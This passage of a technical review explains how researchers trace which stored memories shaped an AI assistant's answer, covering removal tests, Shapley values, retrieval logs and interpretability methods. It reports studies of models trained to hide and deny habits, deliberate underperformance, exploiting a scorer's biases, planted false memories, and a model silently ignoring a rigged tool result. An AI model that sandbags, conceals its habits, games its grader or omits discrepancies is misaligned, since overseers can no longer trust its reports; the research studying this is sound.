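These conditions were unnatural, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes follow-up studies on injected concepts. One repeated the experiment with open models to test whether they detect an anomaly only because the injection makes the text look unusual. In another, models trained to detect injections did so with up to 95.5 percent accuracy and identified 71.2 percent of concepts they had not been trained on. Models may therefore be able to do more than they show by default, but recognising an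 artificial pattern is much simpler than tracing an answer to one of several memories.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe habits they had learned in training. They gave copies of a model known habits, such as playing down fire risks, and trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own. They then tried the adapter on 56 other models with hidden habits they had been trained to deny. An AI investigator using the adapter, with ten guesses for each model, identified the habit in 59 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

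The adapter also produced many false reports. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of responses from two models that had this habit, and in 15.8 percent of responses from models with other habits. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits but never the aim behind them.

Shenoy and colleagues distinguish reports about lasting traits from reports about current internal states. For example, a trait report that an assistant gives too much weight to health information would be useful to its developer, but it wouldn't establish that health information shaped last night's list of restaurants.

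### Why a good average does not identify one memory

A user who asks about an answer gets one explanation, while NSG averages over thousands. At an NSG of 35 percent, predictors still make 65 percent of the errors they would have made without explanations. The user can't tell whether their explanation is helpful or highly misleading. Hong and Roth's participants became more confident with hardly any gain in accuracy. A model's stated confidence might help users tell helpful explanations from misleading ones. In Mayne's early experiments, explanations tended to be more useful when the model expressed more confidence, but the researchers present this as a direction for further work. They also warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

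An explanation can even help a reader predict a model's answers accurately while naming the wrong memory. Suppose the assistant excluded ordinary restaurants only because of the diagnosis, but says it chose gluten-free places because the user once asked for gluten-free recipes. A reader would expect its next list, of bakeries or hotels with breakfast, to be gluten-free too, and would be right, because both memories imply the same rule. The prediction fails only when one of the memories is missing, for example when the user deletes the recipe chat and still gets gluten-free restaurants.

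Mayne's test can expose a wrong reason when the changed question alters the feature that the explanation names. If a model says that age decided its diagnosis but gives the same answer for a much older patient, someone who relied on that explanation to predict the new answer would probably be wrong. A version for personal memory would have to vary what the model remembers, giving it the remembered diagnosis without the recipe chat and then the recipe chat without the diagnosis. The model's explanation could be used to predict how its answer would change, but only running the assistant again without the memory would show whether the prediction was right.

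## Removing memories to see whether the answer changes

A developer who doubts an assistant's explanation can remove a memory from the context and have the model answer again. If ordinary restaurants return to the list when the recipe chat is removed, the chat had affected the list. The test relies on what the model does, not on what it writes about itself, so a convincing but false explanation can't affect the result, although the way the developer runs the test can. When two memories contain much the same information, removing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, which can make it look as if neither mattered.

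### Running the test

For the restaurant list, the test has five steps:

1. Save the context behind the original answer, including the retrieved memories.
2. Choose the feature of the answer that needs explaining. Here it is that every restaurant on the list is gluten-free.
3. Have the model answer many times from the full context, and record how often the feature appears.
4. Take out one memory, leave the others in place, and repeat step 3.
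5. Subtract the second rate from the first.

The result is the memory's *leave-one-out effect*. Let M stand for all the retrieved memories, and v(S) for the probability of a gluten-free list when the model sees only the memories in a set S. The leave-one-out effect of memory i is then

d(i) = v(M) − v(M without i).

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fixes the set of retrieved memories in this way before removing any of them, so that a new search can't change the answer.

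The repeated answers are necessary because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model produces a gluten-free list 90 percent of the time, with or without a certain memory. If we compare one answer from each context, the two will differ 18 percent of the time, and in half of those cases the memory will seem to have made the list gluten-free. With 20 answers from each context, the margin of error on the difference is still about 19 percentage points, and with 500 it falls to about 4.

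A developer can also set the model to choose the most likely next word every time, which removes most of the randomness. But an irrelevant change to the context can still change the answer. *ConMem*, which uses comparisons to decide whether a memory is worth saving, used this setting and still needed a separate check that the memory had caused each difference. Without that check, the share of correct decisions fell from 75.2 to 55.1 percent, below the 72.2 percent that would have come from saving every memory. The check also separated helpful uses of a memory from risky ones, so unrelated differences probably account for only part of the drop.

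### Position, searches and traces

Removing a memory also changes the position of the ones after it. *ConMem* cites earlier research in which models had trouble recalling information from the middle of a long context, so a memory might gain or lose influence just because its position changed. A developer can fill the gap with neutral text of the same length, or repeat the test with the memories in several orders and average the results. Yang and colleagues store one result for each set of memories, whatever their order, so their method would not detect position effects.

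It matters more whether the system searches its store again. If the original search found the recipe chat but missed the diagnosis, removing the chat from the saved context might cut the rate of gluten-free lists from 90 to 10 percent. Deleting the chat from the store and searching again might leave the rate at 90 percent, because the new search can retrieve the diagnosis instead. Both results are correct, but the first shows what the chat contributed to the answer the user received, while the second shows what will happen if the user deletes the chat.

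As a compromise, Behnam and Wang replace the removed memory with the next-ranked one. This keeps the number of memories in the context the same in both conditions, but the result mixes the effect of the old memory with that of its replacement.

Information from a memory can also appear elsewhere in the context. If the model has written "the user has coeliac disease" in its reasoning trace, or used the diagnosis to word a web search, deleting the memory but keeping the trace or search results leaves most of the information in place. The developer therefore has to regenerate everything that came after the memory.

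### When either memory is enough

Suppose the search finds all three memories from the restaurant example: the diagnosis (A), the recipe chat (B) and the home city (C). The chance that every restaurant on the list is gluten-free is 0.1 with neither A nor B, and 0.9 with A, B or both. C does not affect this chance.

With everything in the context, the chance of a gluten-free list is 0.9. Without the diagnosis (A), it is still 0.9, because the recipe chat (B) is enough. The leave-one-out effect of A is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the effect of B is also 0, because the diagnosis is enough without it. A developer who removed one memory at a time would conclude that no memory made the list gluten-free, but removing A and B together would cut the chance to 0.1.

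The *Shapley value* deals with this by considering other contexts as well. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Imagine adding the memories to an empty context one at a time and giving each memory credit for the change it makes on arrival. A memory's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. These are imagined orders of arrival, which have nothing to do with where a memory stands in the text. Three memories have six of them:

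| Order of arrival | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives | Change when C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full context and the empty one. For K memories, the general formula is

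φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of memories that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of memories in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the memories in S arrive before i.

Zero is the right figure for a user who wants to know whether deleting the diagnosis would bring back ordinary restaurants, but not for one who wants to know whether the diagnosis had anything to do with the list. The Shapley value credits both memories, but nothing a user could do to the diagnosis alone would change the rate by 0.4. Adding it to an empty context raises the rate by 0.8, and deleting it from the full one changes nothing.

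The Shapley value also does not show how the two memories combine. In the table below, A has the same Shapley value in three quite different situations.

| How A and B combine | Neither | One of them | Both | A added to an empty context | A removed from the full context | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
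| Only both together work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Yang and colleagues calculate an interaction score that distinguishes these cases. They take the chance of the answer with both memories, subtract the chance with each one alone, and add back the chance with neither. Here the score is −0.8 if either memory is enough, 0 if each adds its own share, and +0.8 if only both together work. A user would learn much more from an explanation that gave both this score and the leave-one-out effect than from one that gave only one of them.

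Even the complete set of probabilities doesn't show which memory the model relied on when it had both. It might have used the diagnosis alone and drawn on the recipe chat only after the diagnosis was removed. A researcher would have to take measurements inside the network to find out.

### What MeClear found

Yang and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They study harmful memories, so the values are negative. If two memories are interchangeable and either one alone lowers the chance of a correct answer by Δ, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/2. With r interchangeable memories, each one's Shapley value is −Δ/r.

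Explanations based on the formula with r memories can leave out memories that together decided the answer. For example, a user who has mentioned coeliac disease in ten chats might have ten interchangeable memories, each with a Shapley value of 0.08. A source panel that listed only memories with values above 0.1 would omit all ten.

MeClear estimates Shapley values from a random sample of orders. It then removes the memories it scores as most harmful from the context, but not from the store, and checks that the answer has improved. Yang and colleagues tested it on 745 cases built from questions about ten long conversations. In each case, the model Kimi-k2.6 answered the question correctly from its retrieved memories until the researchers planted one or two false ones. They ran the model to check that each proposed error worked as intended, and only about 15 percent did.

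The table shows how often the model answered correctly again, twice in a row, after each method removed the memories it identified as harmful.

| Planted error | Cases | Leave-one-out | MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false memory | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two false memories, either enough to spoil the answer | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two false memories, harmful only together | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |

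The 92 percent figure is calculated from leave-one-out's overall rate of 56.8 percent, and is approximate because the paper's totals don't quite match its group figures. Nearly all of MeClear's advantage came from cases where either false memory was enough on its own. In those cases, leave-one-out identified 12.3 percent of the false memories and MeClear identified 83.2 percent. In the other cases, leave-one-out did about as well as MeClear at restoring the answer.

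Another method, ContextCite, removes random groups of memories and fits a formula that gives each memory a weight. It restored 81.5 percent of the answers overall, against 82.3 percent for MeClear, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit seems to come from removing several memories at once, and Shapley values are only one way to use the results. A language model that read the context and picked out the harmful memories, without any reruns, restored only about 44 percent.

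In one case, the correct answer was that John was in Italy in December 2023, but two planted memories, worded slightly differently, gave the month as January. The model's score fell from 1.0 to 0.5 with either or both of them in the context, so removing only one made no difference. MeClear gave the two memories values of −0.094 and −0.219 and removed both, which restored the correct answer. The second value is more than twice the first, even though the memories had the same effect when tested separately. MeClear sampled only 16 orders, so this gap may well be chance and isn't good evidence that one memory mattered more.

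All of these questions had a known right answer, and the researchers knew which memories were false because they had planted them. An auditor could also plant false memories. A list of restaurants has no single right answer, so the developer would need a reliable way to check the feature in question, such as a program that looks up whether each restaurant is gluten-free.

### What the test costs

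Yang and colleagues give no running times, but their settings are enough to count how many different contexts a developer would have to test. A context of seven memories corresponds to five retrieved memories and two planted ones.

| Memories in the context | One removal at a time | 16 sampled orders | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | up to 80 | 128 |
| 20 | 21 | up to 306 | 1,048,576 |

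The system then has to answer repeatedly in each context, and those answers have to be graded. At 100 answers per context, explaining one answer that drew on 20 memories would take 2,100 answers with single removals and up to 30,600 with sampled removal orders. Companies are unlikely to do this for every reply, but they could do it for a reply that a user has complained about.

Sampling fewer orders saves money but reduces accuracy. MeClear ranked 67.6 percent of the false memories at the top with four orders and 85.9 percent with 16. Yang and colleagues also derive a worst-case guarantee, but it is too conservative to help in choosing how many orders to sample. For five memories, it requires about 4,200 sampled orders to put all the values within 0.05 of the truth with 95 percent probability, even though five memories have only 120 possible orders.

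### Testing each memory alone

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) adds one memory to an empty context instead of removing one from a full context. The method scores an answer written with that memory, subtracts the score of an answer written without any memory, and keeps the memory if the difference is positive.

In the restaurant example, the diagnosis and the recipe chat would each score 0.8, so this test would detect both. But the scores add up to 1.6, twice the change that the two memories produce together. If the memories changed the answer only in combination, each would score 0 and the method would discard both.

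The method also tests an altered copy of each memory, which is meant to exclude memories whose benefit is fragile. It requires the original to score at least as well as the copy. But a memory whose benefit disappears completely in the altered copy would meet this requirement, so the rule doesn't exclude fragile memories.

Srivastava tested the method on 87 questions, 54 of which came with a planted harmful memory. GPT-4.1 scored an average of 0.846 with the selected memories and 0.839 with memories from an ordinary similarity search. The published rates imply that the search put 53 of the 54 harmful memories into the context, while the new method included none. That zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method could see labels that marked some memories as harmful. Behnam and Wang also object that the method needs the correct answer to score each memory, and an assistant in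 use doesn't have that answer.

With the similarity search, GPT-4.1 reached the passing score on 68 of the 87 questions. Only 34 questions had no harmful memory in the context, so it must have passed at least 34 of the other 53. In each of those cases, it gave a good answer even though the context included a misleading memory on the right topic. A source panel that listed everything retrieved would have included that memory.

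### A refund that nobody asked for

Agents that work through many steps are harder to test, because each step builds on earlier ones. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund when a customer asks about a delayed delivery. The cause is a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. Nothing has failed, so there is no error message to investigate, and the customer may well be pleased.

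Their method, *agentic attribution*, looks for such causes in two stages. The first stage gives the model the record of the run piece by piece, in the original order, and calculates after each piece the probability of the action the model eventually took. Pieces that raise this probability sharply get a high score. Because the method reads probabilities directly, it doesn't need hundreds of sampled answers, but users of a commercial assistant usually can't see those probabilities. The method also suits a short action such as a refund better than a list of restaurants. The probability of one exact list depends on the home city as much as on the diagnosis, so it would not isolate what made the list gluten-free.

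Overlapping memories are a problem here too, because the credit each one gets depends on their order in the record. If the diagnosis comes first, it raises the chance of a gluten-free list from 0.1 to 0.9 and gets all the credit, leaving none for the recipe chat that follows. If the chat comes first, it gets all the credit instead. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over all the orders, while this stage uses only the actual order.

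In the second stage, Qian and colleagues score the individual sentences within the most influential pieces:

score(s) = [log p(all) − log p(all without s)] + [log p(s alone) − log p(all)],

where p is the probability of the action given the text in brackets. The first difference is a leave-one-out effect. The second measures how well the sentence does on its own, which helps when two sentences overlap. Removing the diagnosis or the recipe chat changes nothing, just as removing the home city does. But either of the first two is enough for a gluten-free list on its own, and the home city is not, so both rank above it.

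The refund isn't one of the four cases the paper analyses in detail. The closest is a family finance assistant that recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The message that scored highest was an earlier one in which the user described ignoring the assistant's advice and buying an expensive laptop, which then paid off. The highest-scoring sentence in that message was about earning back $800 through freelance work.

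The evaluation used nine runs of Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for leave-one-out. With so few runs, the gap may amount to only a couple of sentences. The scores also measure agreement with human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If the model had acted on a sentence that no sensible person would have picked, a method that correctly identified it would have scored lower.

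### Why retrieval logs are not enough

All of these methods need extra runs of the model. Many companies already log which memories the system retrieved for each answer, and some also record whether the answer succeeded. Estimating each memory's effect from those logs would take almost no computation, but *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that the usual way of retrieving memories makes such estimates impossible.

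Most systems retrieve the same number of memories, k, for every question. Behnam's simplest example has four memories, which the system retrieves two at a time. Suppose the chance of a good answer is a baseline plus the values of the two memories retrieved. The baseline could be 0.1 and the four values 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, or the baseline could be 0 and the values 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Memories retrieved | Baseline 0.1 | Baseline 0 |
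|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3 | 0 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 |

The two sets of values predict the same outcome for every pair, so adding more pairs could not distinguish them. A baseline of 0.2 with values of 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05 fits equally well. We can tell from the log that memory 1 is worth 0.1 more than memory 2, but not whether memory 4 helps, harms or has no effect.

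The same thing happens for any k. If you add s to the value of every memory and subtract k × s from the baseline, every prediction stays the same. Behnam proves that with a fixed k, no log, however long, determines the value of any memory, even if the model allows memories to interact. Standard statistical software will still produce a number for each memory without indicating that the data don't support it.

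A log can also fail to determine a memory's value for reasons other than fixed retrieval size. If a system always retrieves the diagnosis and the recipe chat together, its log can determine at most their combined value. If each question has its own set of memories and the system answers it only once, the log can determine the value of at most one memory in each set. Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none determined the value of any single memory.

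Behnam also argues that a deployed assistant can't experiment, because it can't go back and retrieve combinations of memories it never used. This is true if success depends on the user's reaction, since nobody reacted to the answers the assistant didn't give. It is less of an obstacle if a developer can check a feature of the answer without the user. With the saved context, a developer can still remove the diagnosis a week later and see whether the list stays gluten-free.

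### Changing retrieval so that the log is informative

Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, first identifies which values a log determines. It estimates those values with a margin of error and reports the rest as undetermined. It treats memories that the system always retrieves together as a single unit with one value.

LEDGER also changes what the system retrieves, so that later logs determine more of the values. It varies the number of memories retrieved and gives about 40 percent of the places to relevant memories retrieved least often. Both changes matter. In a test on 300 questions about Wikipedia articles, each repeated 24 times, the full method determined 79.7 percent of the values, while varying the number alone determined only 0.1 percent. When only the number varied, the smaller sets for each question were always part of the larger ones, so the baseline was as hard to determine as before.

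On 1,600 other questions of the same kind, the new retrieval lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.9 to 4.2. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points on questions for which the ordinary search had already found all the evidence, because the less-used memories pushed out ones that the model needed, and rose by 0.7 points on the rest. On a collection of long conversations, where the ordinary search found only about a quarter of the relevant memories, LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Personal assistants may be more like the conversations, because their searches often seem to miss the relevant memory. But no user asks the same question 24 times, so a personal log would probably determine fewer values.

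A value from LEDGER isn't necessarily a causal effect either. The system chooses memories based on the question, so a memory it retrieves mostly for hard questions will tend to accompany failures, whether or not it caused them. Behnam accepts this and describes the values as associations.

These effects are also averages over many questions. The coeliac diagnosis might decide every answer about food and affect nothing else. If one question in 30 is about food, an effect of 0.8 on those answers becomes an average of less than 0.03. This proportion is realistic, since Behnam and Wang found that 77 of 109 required memories in one benchmark were relevant to only one question in 30. They estimated effects by filling some places in the context with randomly chosen memories. Estimates made for a particular question ranked a required memory above an unneeded one 78 percent of the time, compared with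 58 percent when they pooled the questions and 50 percent expected from guessing. An average may help a company decide which memories to examine more closely, but a user who asks why last night's restaurants were all gluten-free needs the effect on that one answer.

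## What the model's internal activity can reveal about memory use

When removing memories can't show which of two a model relied on, some researchers examine the model's calculations. A language model turns each word or piece of a word in its context into a long list of numbers, then revises those numbers in dozens of layers until they give a probability for every possible next word. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers, called *activations*, but it is much harder to work out which of them carried information from a memory into the answer.

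### Attention weights

Information moves between words through components called *attention heads*. When the model writes a word, each head gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then copies information from those words in proportion to their weights. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the saved diagnosis while the model writes "gluten-free", that suggests, but does not prove, that the diagnosis was the source.

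An attention weight measures how much a head took from a word, but not what it took or whether later layers used it. Different heads can also attend to different words. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a small model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended strongly to the three distances he had kicked, while two others attended strongly to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

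Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance and could often be changed without much effect on the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model rather than the weights alone. When they trained models to use different attention weights, those weights did worse than the originals in a simple diagnostic test. Both papers studied networks that were older and much simpler than those behind today's assistants.

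Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns which heads to trust. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × a(h, s),

where a(h, s) is the attention that head h pays to the source while the model writes the answer, and θ(h) is the trust placed in that head. To set θ, the researchers took 2,000 training examples, removed random groups of words 32 times from each, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the values of θ that best predicted those changes. For a new answer, AT2 needs only the attention weights.

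AT2's scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that run many new removals for every answer. They did better than gradients or averaged attention, and averaged attention did particularly poorly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. AT2's causal evidence comes from the removals used in training. Its scores for a new answer are predictions, so a developer who needs to be sure about one memory still has to remove it and check the effect.

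### From a gradient to a citation

A gradient measures how much the probability of an output word would change if the numbers representing a context word changed very slightly. Deleting a memory is a much larger change, so gradients and deletion can give different results. If the memories of a diagnosis and a recipe chat are each enough to make the model write a gluten-free list, slightly weakening either one may make no difference, so both may get a gradient score near zero.

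Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use gradients to produce citations. Their method, MIRAGE, needs the question, the retrieved documents, the model's answer and the weights. It first finds the words in the answer that depended on the documents. For each position in the answer, it calculates the probabilities of the next word with and without the documents, keeping the answer so far in place. The difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

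m = Σ P(w) × log [P(w) / Q(w)],

where P(w) is the probability of word w with the documents, Q(w) is its probability without them, and the sum runs over all possible words.

Suppose an assistant's next word can only be "gluten-free" or "Italian". With the memories in the context, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and without them they are 0.1 and 0.9. Then m = 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log (1/9), or about 1.76. If the memories did not change the probabilities, m would be 0. MIRAGE selects the words whose m is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

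The second step links each selected word to the documents. MIRAGE looks up what the model would have written in that position without them, which here is "Italian". It then puts the documents back and calculates the gradient of

p("gluten-free") − p("Italian")

with respect to each context word. A large gradient means that a small change to that context word would shift the balance between the two options. MIRAGE keeps the 5 percent of context words with the largest gradients and cites the documents that contain them. The whole calculation takes two passes through the model and one gradient calculation for each selected word.

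In the first test, people had labelled whether each retrieved document supported a short answer, in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with them 83.4 percent of the time, or 86.7 percent when the researchers used 142 labelled examples to set its threshold. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that judged whether one text supports another agreed with them 84.2 percent of the time, with the help of machine translation.

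The second test used longer answers from two 7-billion-parameter models. The table compares MIRAGE's citations with those the models wrote themselves. *Precision* measures whether each citation helps support its sentence, and *recall* measures whether the cited documents together support each sentence.

| Model | Measure | Model's own citations | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Precision | 41.4 | 44.7 |
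| | Recall | 24.3 | 46.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | Precision | 37.9 | 26.2 |
| | Recall | 19.8 | 29.1 |

MIRAGE's gain in recall is partly due to a weak baseline, since the models gave no citation for more than half of their sentences. For LLaMA 2, MIRAGE found more of the supporting documents but also cited more documents that did not help.

Both tests measure whether a document supports the answer, so a citation that passes is correct but not necessarily faithful. In one example, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms, but the retrieved document described using the code to stop the siren after setting it off by accident. Zephyr cited this document and MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document does not support the sentence. But a model can be influenced by a document it misreads. MIRAGE's threshold is also relative,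 so the missing citation may only mean that other words in the answer depended on the documents more.

Keeping the answer so far in place can also hide the influence of personal memories. Once an assistant has written "Here are some gluten-free restaurants", that phrase is enough to steer the rest of the list, even without the memories. MIRAGE could then link the word "gluten-free" to the diagnosis but find no link between the diagnosis and the restaurants.

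### Newer attribution methods

AT2 is one of several later approaches to the same problem. Another, *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), finds the most relevant sentence in the context, then compares the output of each attention head and layer with and without that sentence. In a small Qwen model, the heads whose output changed most were mainly in the higher layers.

*FACTUM* (2026) detects false citations by combining four internal scores. The scores cover attention and the *feed-forward* layers, which seem to hold much of what a model learned in training. *FACTUM* found that strong feed-forward activity contributed to correct citations. Such activity is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored a retrieved memory and answered from its weights.

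Other researchers have returned to removing passages and tried to do it with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate the leave-one-out effects of all the passages at once, assuming the model is stable in a defined sense.

### Finding the parts that carry a preference

Another approach is to change the model's activity and see how the output changes. Van Dort and Heuss copied activity between runs to find out what makes a model cite. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60 percent of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single head in a run that lacked a citation typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. A part of the network can therefore be necessary for a behaviour but far from enough to produce it on its own.

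Amplifying the identified parts by 20 percent made the model supply more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed. On the full set of questions, this also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. These parts control whether the model cites a source, which is different from recording whether it used the source.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry a user's tastes into the output. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less probable the model found a reference text suited to the user:

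contribution(h) = average [loss without head h − loss with all heads],

where a higher loss means that the text was less probable. They call the highest-scoring heads *preference heads*.

That label may be too broad. The formula doesn't compare the result with a run in which the model has no information about the user, so a head that helps with any text could also score well. Zhang and colleagues then amplified the effect of these heads to make the output more personal. On news headlines, this gave the closest match to the reference texts in two of three models. On titles of scholarly papers, in all three models, it gave the lowest word overlap of the four methods tested, which is hard to explain if the heads carry only the user's preferences. Two heads that carry the same preference could also both score zero, as two interchangeable memories can when they are removed one at a time.

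### Information that is present but has less effect than it seems

Researchers can often train a small program, called a *probe*, to read a fact such as the user's age from a model's activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe that finds the user's coeliac diagnosis in the activations shows that the model registered it, but the model may have chosen the restaurants it recommended for other reasons.

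Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how closely internal signals follow behaviour. They wrote 50 sets of conversations that were the same except for cues about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films. They measured the strength of the internal signal as

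s = |activations with cues − activations with neutral text| / |activations for the request alone|,

where the bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers.

When cues suggested a Black user, a stronger signal correlated with a larger change in the recommended films in all five models (correlations from 0.49 to 0.82). When cues suggested an adult, the recommendations changed significantly in only two models, and the correlation in both was practically zero. The strength of the signal therefore doesn't reliably show how much a cue affected the recommendations.

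When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the combined signal in the model's activations was close to the sum of the separate signals, but the change in the recommendations was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the separate changes. Someone who looked only at the activations would have overestimated the combined effect on the recommendations. Some of this shortfall may come from the measure, since a list of five films can change only so much.

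Yan and colleagues tested for causation by removing the part of the activity associated with a cue while the model was writing. This often suppressed the cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But they could remove one cue's influence without disturbing another's only for some models and attributes. An auditor who tried to remove the signal for the diagnosis might also weaken the signal for the recipe chat.

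### Features and circuits

A single activation is hard to interpret because many activations change together. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a small number of active *features* from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature named "coeliac disease" becomes active as the model writes a restaurant list, researchers have measured a pattern that usually accompanies the subject. To show that the pattern affected the list, they have to suppress it and run the model again.

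A feature's label can also be wrong. The blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. A "coeliac disease" feature might likewise respond to any dietary restriction. The post adds that different teams mapping the same model reported different features, so a memory could look decisive on one team's map and be missing from another's.

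In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that a model's own neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the claim, calls it important but says the two figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 percent are not directly comparable. If Cammarata is right, neuron labels should become more trustworthy, but showing that a correctly labelled neuron affected a particular answer would still take an experiment.

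*Circuit tracing* follows features from layer to layer, from the context to the output. This is difficult in the original network because one feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron transforms its input in its own way (Dunefsky and Chlenski, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Researchers therefore train simpler components, called *transcoders*, to imitate parts of the network. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaces both the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A circuit found this way describes the replacement, so to confirm it, a researcher has to make the corresponding change in the original model and see whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

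In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to find out why Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a result it had been given. The user asked for a sum whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

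Their *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect an output, showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 became active while Claude was reading the question, before it called the tool. The tool's result activated a feature for numbers ending in 92. Both features influenced the final answer, the first more strongly. An assistant could similarly retrieve a memory but answer mainly from a conclusion it had already reached. The graph's links are estimates. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether Claude then reported 492.

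### Translating activity into text

The same researchers developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. One model, the *verbalizer*, receives the activations at one word and writes a description. A second model, the *reconstructor*, receives only that description and tries to recover the original numbers. The researchers train the two together to reduce the reconstruction error, and report the result as

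fraction of variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error / total variance.

A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average activations. The trained tools scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations was lost when they were converted to text and back. The lost part could include the detail an auditor is looking for. The tool also reads only one layer of the model, about two-thirds of the way through, and would miss information held elsewhere.

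A description is a hypothesis about what the activations contain, and the reconstructor can help test it. In one experiment, the description of Claude's activity mentioned rabbits before Claude completed a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activity. The intervention worked only about half the time, leading Claude to end the rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

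The descriptions also include false statements about the context, at what the researchers call a substantial rate. For example, the tool produced a statement that a text on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical source that the text did not name. Statements about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and claims that recurred over several words were more often true.

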